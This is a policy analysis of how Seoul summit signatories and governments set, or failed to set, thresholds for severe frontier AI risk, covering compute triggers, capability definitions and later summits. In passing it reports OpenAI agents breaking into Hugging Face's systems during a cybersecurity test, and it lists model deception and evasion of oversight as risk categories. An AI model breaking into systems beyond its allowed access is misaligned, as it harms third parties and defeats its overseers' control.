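In commitment I, the signatories promised to assess risks across a model's whole life, which suggests that an old model stays covered at least while a company still offers it. But they also agreed that every reference to a model means a frontier model, which could mean that a model is no longer covered once it falls behind the frontier. Both readings are reasonable, and each company must choose between them.

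A compute threshold would have the opposite problem, because more and more ordinary models would exceed it over time. A model trained with 3.6 x 10^25 operations in 2024 is still above the EU's threshold in 2026, however ordinary it has become.

The relative definition also allows a signatory to argue that it has no frontier models. Samsung, for example, has published a framework for AI that runs on devices, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Models that run on devices are far less capable than frontier models, so a company in Samsung's position may have very little to assess.

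### Who can hold the companies to it

The signatories accepted three constraints on how they set their thresholds. The first is that they should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The companies promised only to listen to these actors, although a report carried by Nordot said the actors would define the thresholds. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for 11 of the 20 signatories is the United States. Other countries where people use the models have no equivalent role, though a company may still consult them. A government can object to a company's threshold, but it would need a law to make the company change it.

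Under the Seoul commitments, companies' thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. In May 2024 this had little effect on numbers, because neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Hiroshima code contained one. It could matter a great deal if governments later agreed on a shared threshold, because signatories based in those countries would already have said that their own should match it. This is the closest the signatories came to accepting a common number. The promise would not apply to companies whose governments had not joined the agreement, and China, for one, did not sign the declaration that national leaders adopted in Seoul.

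The third constraint is that companies should publicly explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. A good example is hard to evade because outsiders can compare it with what the company later releases. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but should still share them with trusted actors. Publicity also depends on outsiders reading what companies publish, and the Effective Altruism Forum post complained that people paid almost no attention to the contents of existing frameworks or to whether companies were following them.

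The commitments carry no penalty for noncompliance, and by late 2025 eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework. There was reason from the start to doubt that companies would comply. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that four developers had agreed around the Bletchley summit to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to models before release, and that three had reportedly not done so by late April 2024. The magazine asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

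In September 2026, six of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) accepted firmer outside checks in an accord with the White House. Independent auditors are to examine their controls, and board committees are to oversee the results. The accord is also voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control, none of which includes a threshold for acceptable risk.

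### The reason given for flexibility

The companies gave one reason their approaches might change, "the evolving state of the science", and promised to announce any changes publicly and explain them. Several supporters praised this flexibility in the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on refining methods alongside the science, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto liked the room for change. Such a press release is unlikely to include objections, but these comments are consistent with the text of the commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made a more political argument that flexible voluntary commitments could win companies' support and eventually lead to an informal consensus across the industry.

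Immature science is a good reason not to fix a common limit on acceptable risk. In 2024, a shared figure for the tolerable chance of an AI-assisted attack would have been largely guesswork. The Effective Altruism Forum post similarly says that where companies set their own thresholds is crucial but hard to make commitments about.

The argument is weaker for the definition of who is covered. Developers could already estimate training compute, even without an agreed standard for what to include. The signatories could also have revised a compute figure as the science developed, as they planned to do with their methods. They gave no reason in the text for choosing a comparison with the most advanced models instead.

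Some who welcomed the commitments wanted thresholds that would work across companies and borders. Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese centre for long-term AI research, said in the same press release that thresholds need to be "interoperable". Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, called international agreement on red lines vital. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would try to identify shared thresholds themselves.

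## What thresholds did the companies write, and did any use compute?

Most companies that published a safety framework based their thresholds on what a model can do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also used compute in their early frameworks, but only to decide when a model needed testing again.

### Who published a framework

The signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. By mid-March, METR had listed frameworks from 11 companies. Ten of these were among the original 16 signatories, so at most ten signatories met the deadline. One of the ten, xAI, had published only a draft.

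The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original signatories in February and found that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published something. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project also described all the companies' risk thresholds, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, as vague and incomplete.

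By December 2025, Nvidia had published its framework, bringing the total to 12. METR listed six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The total also excludes IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered only AI that runs on devices. Some of these eight may have published qualifying frameworks since. Nine of the 11 American signatories were in the total, compared with three of the other nine (Cohere, G42 and Naver). None of the three Chinese signatories had a framework.

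METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds, the central element of these frameworks, in nine of the 12, but not in those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. It also found that only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. So a year and a half after Seoul, six of the 20 signatories had published all three. Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten the relevant passages.

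### The thresholds in 2026

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* and the framework of the Abu Dhabi company G42.

| Company | Risk domain | Form of threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
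| Anthropic | Catastrophic risks | Capability thresholds, with the company's own plans kept apart from its recommendations to the industry | Risk reports, with rules for external review; some commitments depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | "High" if a capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
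| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a merged domain for misalignment and AI research | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels in some domains | Mitigation plans for when a model reaches a level |
| Meta | Catastrophic threat scenarios, including weaponization | Whether the model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a scenario | A set list of measures if the company can't mitigate a critical risk |
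| G42, as quoted by METR | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity | Whether the model could, for example, guide a beginner in biology towards a weapon | Substantially enhanced safeguards |

None of the five defines unacceptable risk by an amount of training compute. All the thresholds are in words, and most depend on how much a model helps a certain kind of person.

OpenAI applied its higher threshold for the first time in September 2026, when it classified its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards and preparing the model for release, so even its most serious threshold is not a "red line" in Schuett and colleagues' sense.

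OpenAI also has a second set of thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which contains risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The last two aren't among the three categories in its Preparedness Framework. The newer Governance Framework uses terms from EU law, such as "systemic risk", so OpenAI probably wrote it at least partly to meet legal duties.

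### Compute as a reason to test again

Training compute counts operations, but better algorithms let a developer get the same performance from fewer of them. *Effective compute* adjusts for this. It is roughly the amount of computation the developer would have needed to reach the same performance with its older methods:

effective compute = training compute x gain in algorithmic efficiency

If a company doubles its training compute and its algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

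In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute. It also promised tests every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable with very little extra training compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still used the fourfold step to help decide whether a new model differed enough from the last fully assessed one to need a full assessment. By then Anthropic had lengthened the interval for fine-tuning and similar improvements to six months.

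*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a May 2024 document archived in AGORA, set a larger step. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Three invented cases show how these triggers differ from the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 operations.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
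| Compute of the last model tested | 2 x 10^24 | 8 x 10^24 | 1 x 10^26 |
| Compute of the new model | 6 x 10^24 | 1.2 x 10^25 | 2 x 10^26 |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | 2x | 1.5x | 2x |
| Rise in effective compute | 6x | 2.25x | 4x |
| Fourfold trigger (Anthropic) | Test | No test | Test |
| Sixfold trigger (Google DeepMind) | Test | No test | No test |
| Above the EU's threshold? | No | Yes, for the first time | Yes, as before |

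In case A, a small developer has made a big advance, and both triggers require new tests even though the model remains below the legal threshold. In case B, a modest improvement happens to take the developer past 10^25, so it acquires legal duties for a model that may be little more capable than its predecessor. In case C, the two companies would treat the same advance differently, and the advance changes nothing under the EU's threshold because the older model had already passed it.

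A relative trigger is measured from the last model the company tested, so small increases add up. If four successive models each raise effective compute by half, the total rise is about fivefold, and the fourth model would set off Anthropic's fourfold trigger. A relative trigger also doesn't become outdated in the way a fixed figure does. Heim and Koessler reported that training compute was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, models would reach the fourfold trigger once a year and the sixfold trigger about every 15 or 16 months, and sooner once algorithmic gains are included.

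But a government could hardly use such a trigger to decide which companies a law covers. A new company has no earlier model to compare with, and outsiders can't check the efficiency gain because developers keep their training methods secret.

Neither step still appears to be used as a trigger. Anthropic has reorganised its policy around periodic risk reports, which have their own rules on scope and timing. Google DeepMind now describes protocols for detecting dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life, and its account of version 3.0 of its framework calls early-warning evaluations the core of its risk assessment (Google DeepMind, 2025). The companies with the most experience of compute triggers seem to have moved away from them, which is some evidence that the triggers were not very useful. It is not much evidence about a fixed compute threshold for scope, since neither company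 had used compute to set scope.

### Would two companies classify the same model alike?

Biological weapons are the best domain for comparing thresholds because all nine companies with capability thresholds cover them. METR set several of the companies' definitions side by side in December 2025.

Suppose tests show that a model can guide someone with no scientific training through making and releasing a known pathogen, but can't help experts design a new one. Microsoft would rate this model Critical, the highest of its four levels, because it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known threat. OpenAI would rate it High, the lower of its two levels. To reach OpenAI's Critical level, the model would have to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production process without human help.

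Microsoft and OpenAI define "High" and "Critical" differently, which a reader comparing their reports could easily miss. The practical difference may be smaller than the labels suggest, because OpenAI also requires safeguards before it releases a High model. But a law or treaty that applied to "critical" models would cover this model under Microsoft's definition and not under OpenAI's.

The definitions also differ in what the model must help the user do. OpenAI's High threshold requires help with creating a known threat. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a weapon and also deploy it. A model that was excellent at laboratory work but useless for delivery would cross OpenAI's threshold and arguably not Anthropic's.

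The companies also differed in what they compared a model with. OpenAI measures the help its model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI. Meta's original framework asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If anyone could already download a rival's model that gave the same help, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still count the help in full, but Meta could have argued that its model enabled nothing unique. This difference matters more as models spread, because under Meta's standard each new model looks safer just because it was released later.

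Google DeepMind's version 3.0 is the hardest to compare with the others. It classified attackers by resources, whereas most of the companies classify them by skill, and its threshold depended on whether help to "low to medium resourced actors" would add expected harm at a severe scale. A rich amateur fits Microsoft's definition because he is low-skilled, but may fall outside Google DeepMind's because he is well resourced. Expected harm also depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed, which no test of a model can establish.

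The companies would presumably agree about a model that gives no useful help and about one that can design and produce a new pandemic agent by itself. They would disagree about many models in between, where a threshold is needed.

More numbers wouldn't necessarily fix this. According to METR, xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Two models' scores on the same benchmark can at least be compared, but someone still has to show that a given score corresponds to real danger. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young. That is reasonable for a company's internal decisions, but outsiders have no agreed test for words like "meaningful" and "significant".

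The frameworks also cover different harms. METR found that Google DeepMind's version 3.0 covers harmful manipulation, Nvidia's framework covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation. It is hard to compare how strict two companies are on a risk that only one of them tracks.

### Revisions that tightened the frameworks

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. It published the first version four days before the Seoul commitments and the second on 4 February 2025, just before the deadline. The first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the second also covered deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims.

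Independent reviewers judged the April 2026 update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an improvement, mainly because of its new Tracked Capability Levels and stronger security standard. They found its new governance section thin and objected that the company still relied on its own judgment with little external accountability.

Meta's revision was stricter in some ways and looser in others. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the April 2026 version as significantly more rigorous, and the change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" supports that. A model can contribute substantially to an attack even if other models would have helped just as much, so the new threshold should cover more models.

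However, Meta became less explicit about how it would respond to a critical risk it can't mitigate. In the first version, it said it would "stop development" and take the measures listed in a table. In the corresponding sentence of the second version, it promises only the measures in the table.

### Anthropic's rewrite and the question of competitors

Anthropic made the most contested change. In version 2.2 of its policy, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the first version required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if its safeguards weren't ready before its models reached the next level.

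In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a conditional promise. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years with its Responsible Scaling Policy had taught it about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to keep what worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. One shortcoming was that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than the company had expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. In version 3.0, Anthropic also separated what it would do alone from what it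 thought the whole industry should do, which it had previously combined.

Anthropic had written and applied capability thresholds for longer than any other signatory, yet it admitted that it was hard to tell when a model had reached one. Capability thresholds may therefore be difficult to apply at other companies too, even if they are the right way to define danger.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its response "The end of voluntary pauses". The case for Anthropic's condition is that if the most careful developer stops while the others carry on, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. But in a close race, when a company is most tempted to release a model too early, nobody has a significant lead, so the condition for pausing might never be met.

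Before Anthropic added such a condition, OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. Such clauses can reinforce each other. If one company relaxes its safeguards because a rival has, a third can cite both. Anthropic explained its change publicly, as it had agreed to do in Seoul, but the new condition is hard to reconcile with its unconditional pledge there to hold back models that exceed its thresholds.

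Other parts of the rewrite are stricter. Anthropic now has a public roadmap of graded safety goals, and its rules on external review cover how to select reviewers and what access they get. Outsiders should therefore learn more about Anthropic's decisions, though it has promised less about what it will decide. METR's *Published company policies* lists two revisions in April 2026 and one in May, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, so Anthropic issued five versions in under five months. Any comparison of its thresholds with another company's therefore needs to state which version it uses.

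Voluntary pauses continued. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, and its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

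The threshold thus had some effect on OpenAI's conduct, but it is impossible to say how much, because the break-in alone would have been a strong reason to act. OpenAI also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework that month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the additional compute needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protection against large-scale misuse after release.

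## What became of the governments' promise to identify shared thresholds?

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify thresholds for severe AI risk, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit in February 2025. They do not appear to have published a joint proposal by then or since. The closest equivalents are a survey of experts and a two-hour panel discussion.

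### What the ministers planned

In paragraph 1.2 of their statement from the AI Seoul Summit, the ministers acknowledged that governments have a role in identifying the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without appropriate safeguards. In paragraph W3, they said they intended to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify these thresholds and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit.

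An ambition to develop proposals for consideration can fail at several points without anyone breaking their word, and the ministers named no country or organisation to draft the proposals. The UK government's press release from the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made the plan sound firmer by saying that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had not called the thresholds "shared", although it is hard to see why they would prepare proposals together if each country meant to keep its own thresholds.

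Paragraph 1.2 also lists criteria that governments may consider when they assess the risks of a frontier model:

- its capabilities, limitations and propensities (what it tends to do, as well as what it can do)
- its safeguards, including how well they withstand attack and manipulation
- foreseeable uses and misuses
- deployment contexts, including the larger system around the model
- reach
- "other relevant risk factors"

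The list does not mention compute, but its last item is broad enough to include it, as is the same phrase in the commitments that companies had made the day before. Of the items listed, a regulator could most easily count reach, for instance as a number of users.

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said in the press release that companies would set thresholds of risk beyond which they wouldn't release a model, while governments would set thresholds "where risks become severe". A model could therefore exceed a government threshold and still be released if its safeguards were good enough.

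The ministers named two possible sources of severe risk: a model's help with chemical or biological weapons, and its ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not join the statement. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai had promised the day before to set its own thresholds, so for a while a Chinese developer had committed to more on this subject than its government had.

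### The OECD asks about compute

Two months later, the OECD announced its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, citing the Seoul summit as one reason for the growing interest in thresholds. The announcement came on behalf of the three co-chairs of an OECD expert group on the future of AI: the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Chancellery. They did not present the consultation as the drafting stage of the ministers' plan, and a disclaimer distinguished the post's views from the official views of the OECD and its member countries.

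The OECD opened the consultation on 26 July 2024 and later extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October. One of the six questions was about compute thresholds, and another was about alternatives to them. The announcement gave the EU and US thresholds and reported a complaint that such numbers were "somewhat arbitrary". It also noted that some policy documents seemed to treat compute as a stand-in until somebody could define and measure better capability thresholds.

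Forty-five people responded, one by email and the rest in comments on the OECD's website. They included Lennart Heim, a co-author of *Training Compute Thresholds*, and Sara Hooker, who had written a paper on the limitations of such thresholds. Schuett and colleagues found that 25 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and 14 worried that a numerical threshold would soon be out of date, while 19 valued compute as a stand-in for capability that regulators could use before a developer builds or releases a model.

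Twenty-six participants wanted compute thresholds to complement other kinds of threshold, three thought they were enough on their own, and four strongly opposed them. The participants were volunteers, many of them already active in the debate, so the numbers can't be treated as representative. But they suggest that most critics of compute as a measure of risk were still willing to use it alongside other measures.

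Only one participant in the consultation called for global harmonisation when discussing how to set thresholds, which is odd because the consultation cited an international plan to identify them.

### What 166 experts said

Schuett and colleagues invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers outside it to take the expert survey. They extended the deadline three times, and 166 of the 379 people invited (about 44%) took part. Every question was optional, and 116 participants reached the end.

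The table gives average scores, from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), on the role of compute, who should set thresholds and how many there should be.

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| **Compute** | |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk | 1.20 |
| Above a compute threshold, companies should do further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| Above a compute threshold, companies should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
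| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Above a compute threshold, companies should notify the government | 0.65 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| **Who should set thresholds** | |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | -0.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
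| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Companies alone | -1.43 |
| **How many** | |
| Different risk thresholds for different harms | 1.22 |
| Several tiers of capability thresholds | 0.90 |
| More than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
| At least two tiers of compute thresholds | 0.24 |
| Two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.02 |
| A single compute threshold | -0.53 |
| A single risk threshold for unacceptable risk | -0.67 |

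The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest of the 98. Four months earlier in Seoul, companies had promised to do almost exactly that, with only "input" from others. Respondents were also lukewarm about governments acting alone and preferred a broad panel, which is close to the collaboration the ministers had planned.

The experts' agreement that some thresholds should use compute averaged only 0.28, much lower than their scores for the other main types of threshold (1.13 for capability thresholds, 1.07 for risk thresholds and 1.01 for red lines). Their opinions varied more on this statement than on any other, with a standard deviation of 0.97, but they varied almost as much on whether capability thresholds should determine when development pauses (0.958).

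Support rose as the questions became more specific. Respondents were noticeably more supportive of using compute to identify systems for scrutiny than of compute thresholds in general, and more supportive still of further assessments for models above a threshold. Some of this may be due to the wording, since someone who opposes compute thresholds can still agree that a company that exceeds one should examine its model more carefully. The later questions also had fewer respondents.

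The score of -0.53 for a single compute threshold probably does little, if anything, to weaken the case for a shared international figure. People who want no compute threshold would disagree with the statement, as would people who want several. "Single" most naturally means one tier instead of two or more, and countries could agree on two tiers as well as on one. When asked directly, respondents wanted countries to harmonise their thresholds as far as possible (1.14), though they were less keen on making thresholds quantitative (0.62). The two statements about the number of compute thresholds also drew the most "I don't know" answers in the survey, at 12.4% and 13.7%.

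### How much weight the division can bear

The gap that Schuett and colleagues report between companies and everyone else on using compute to pick out systems probably rests on answers from just 12 people at companies and 33 others. All five averages for company respondents in this comparison are multiples of one twelfth (-0.167 is -2/12), and all five for other respondents are multiples of one thirty-third (0.788 is 26/33). If those counts are right, the company average would have turned positive had three of the 12 each answered one step higher.

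The gap is almost a full point on a five-point scale, so it may well be real. But a dozen self-selected respondents can't show what the industry thought, let alone what it told governments.

About two-thirds of respondents also lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada, so the survey is weak evidence of expert opinion in India, Indonesia, Kenya and many of the other countries that joined the Seoul statement. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea and that their questions may have implied they were, a premise some participants objected to.

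The survey shows that ministers had no expert consensus on compute to adopt in autumn 2024. The experts agreed that compute isn't enough on its own but were otherwise divided, mainly for technical reasons. The survey can't explain why the Hiroshima code or the Seoul texts omit a number, because it came after both and its respondents answered as individuals. A government could have read the same results as modest support for a compute filter.

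### November 2024

The researchers presented their preliminary results to the OECD expert group on 14 November 2024, less than three months before the Paris summit. According to the OECD's summary (2024), members questioned whether and when thresholds were appropriate. They thought a threshold might suit cases where risk rises substantially once some value is exceeded, as with speed limits, but might not suit others. They also wanted thresholds to reflect how particular sectors use AI, which is difficult for a model that people use in every sector.

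Some members distinguished two questions that are often conflated under the word "threshold": how risky a system is, which can be studied empirically, at least in principle, and how much risk to tolerate, which is a judgement about values. Others pointed to a large gap between what researchers can measure and what they would like to measure.

The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, so the summary doesn't show whether officials or company staff raised these doubts.

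The group then discussed its work for 2025. One proposal was to take stock of red lines in high-risk industries and identify technically achievable and politically feasible ones for AI. This was the closest proposal to what the Seoul ministers had planned. One expert called it timely because the first provisions of the EU's AI Act were about to take effect, but warned that bans could block useful applications. By the end, the group had settled on scenarios for how AI capabilities might develop and affect areas such as health care and education. The members considered this kind of work their comparative advantage, and they were probably right, but the OECD group best placed to turn the survey into a proposal had chosen another subject.

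### The Paris session

On 7 February 2025, the day the OECD launched its reporting framework, it also held a session on thresholds outside Paris with the UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute that month). The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cited the ministers' ambition and included the hope of "greater international consensus in approaches to risk assessment". It scheduled two panels over two hours. The listed speakers included people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), as well as specialists in nuclear safety and aerospace engineering, but no ministers.

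The organisers' account, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, begins its findings with a warning about analogies. The participants discussed the American aviation standard of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which Koessler and colleagues cite. They thought a similar figure would be hard to set for AI because frontier systems are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from, and because the systems are general-purpose, so nobody can list in advance all the ways they might cause harm.

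Some participants disputed the first point, because nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Their objection is fair, since regulators didn't wait for decades of accident data. The second obstacle seems harder to overcome. Engineers can't fly an aircraft for a billion hours to check that it meets the standard, so they estimate the failure rates of its parts and work out how those failures would combine. Doing the same for a language model would require estimating how often millions of strangers will try to misuse it, and how often they will succeed.

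Participants agreed that a threshold is useful only if somebody can assess a system against it. They reported measurement difficulties with all three main types of threshold, including compute. Another problem was translating a limit on risk into a test result. Suppose a government decides that AI may not raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack by more than some small amount. A company then has to work out which test result corresponds to that amount, and two competent teams could reach very different answers. The organisers linked the variety of existing thresholds to uncertainty about this step.

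Participants saw some convergence in the risks companies track, since many had thresholds for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. They also warned against groupthink, because companies that all copy the same list may overlook other kinds of harm.

They thought thresholds unavoidably contain value judgements, because setting one means deciding "how safe is safe enough?" Somebody has to decide that a probability of one in a billion is low enough, even though the figure looks like an engineering result. The OECD's expert group had said much the same in November. Better science alone could therefore never have produced the ministers' thresholds, because governments would still have had to choose how much risk to accept.

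The organisers ended with a list of open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a system crosses one. They invited anyone working on the answers to email the UK's technology department. Ministers had wanted proposals by that week, but the organisers wrote that the discussions in Paris had "started this urgent process".

### Was there ever a proposal?

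The Seoul governments do not seem to have published a joint proposal. The OECD consultation and survey collected opinions, and the Paris session produced questions. Schuett and colleagues published their full results in August 2025, six months after the target date, and concluded that more research was needed. Officials may still have exchanged drafts in private.

Governments could have started from the five red lines that Western and Chinese scientists agreed on in Beijing in March 2024, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. One is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Governments could have adopted this red line, rejected it or tried to make it more precise. By September 2026, when OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, at least one model had arguably crossed it.

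There were still no shared thresholds in the summer of 2026. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that companies' capability thresholds differed substantially, which made it hard for outsiders to compare them or to verify that a model had crossed one. They warned that without common minimum thresholds, companies could enter a race to the bottom on safety.

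### Paris and New Delhi move on

France and India co-chaired the main AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) never mentions thresholds. Its priorities include wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. In a short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but they do not mention the ministers' own plan.

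The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris text, as Business Standard (2025) reported. The UK had co-hosted the Seoul summit and promoted thresholds more actively than any other government. But the two refusals alone can't explain why the Paris text left thresholds out. Of the 27 countries that had planned in Seoul to identify thresholds, 21 appear on the list of signatories issued that day, along with the EU. China, which had not joined the Seoul statement, also signed. The Paris text thus had wider support than the Seoul one but committed its signatories to less on severe risks.

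A year later, the New Delhi summit drew even more support. Bhavsar (2026), in *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI*, counted 88 countries and international organisations behind its declaration, including the United States, China, the EU and the UK. One of the declaration's seven pillars is secure and trusted AI, and others cover subjects such as economic growth, science and broader access to AI resources, but none is devoted to thresholds for severe risk. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated to member states, opens with the idea that humanity must share the benefits of AI.

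Companies also made two commitments in New Delhi, neither of which requires them to decide when a model is too risky. The OECD later drew on both for its reporting form. One concerns usage data, which India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said would support policy on jobs and other issues, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). The other concerns tests in more languages. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called both "safety commitments", but the label fits the second better, because those tests could help detect dangerous behaviour that tests in English miss.

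*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the summits as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to its real-world impact in New Delhi. Host countries had good reason for this shift, because many governments that joined later have no frontier developers but do have workers, schools and languages that AI will affect. But it left no regular meeting of ministers at which somebody might have asked what had happened to the threshold proposals.

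### The institutes keep the testing work going

One part of the Seoul statement has produced results. In paragraph 1.6, the ministers planned for their AI safety institutes to share best practices and collaborate on testing guidelines. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU set up a network of institutes, whose members include Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the UK and the US.

When the network met in San Diego in December 2025, it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change of focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American institute hosted the meeting and, according to NIST (2026), would continue to advocate "for U.S. interests"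 in the network as well as for high standards of measurement. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published before the New Delhi summit, says shared evaluation methods are meant to build trust and support adoption.

In July 2026, the network returned to Seoul and completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade. It tells them to define exactly what they want to measure, check that the test measures it, and record every change they make.

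It also covers capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. How this is done can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose governments agreed that a model needs extra safeguards once it scores 50% on a test of laboratory knowledge. An institute in one country asks the questions plainly, and the model scores 40%. An institute in another country finds better instructions for the same model and gets 65%. Without common rules on elicitation, the same threshold would require safeguards in one country and not in the other.

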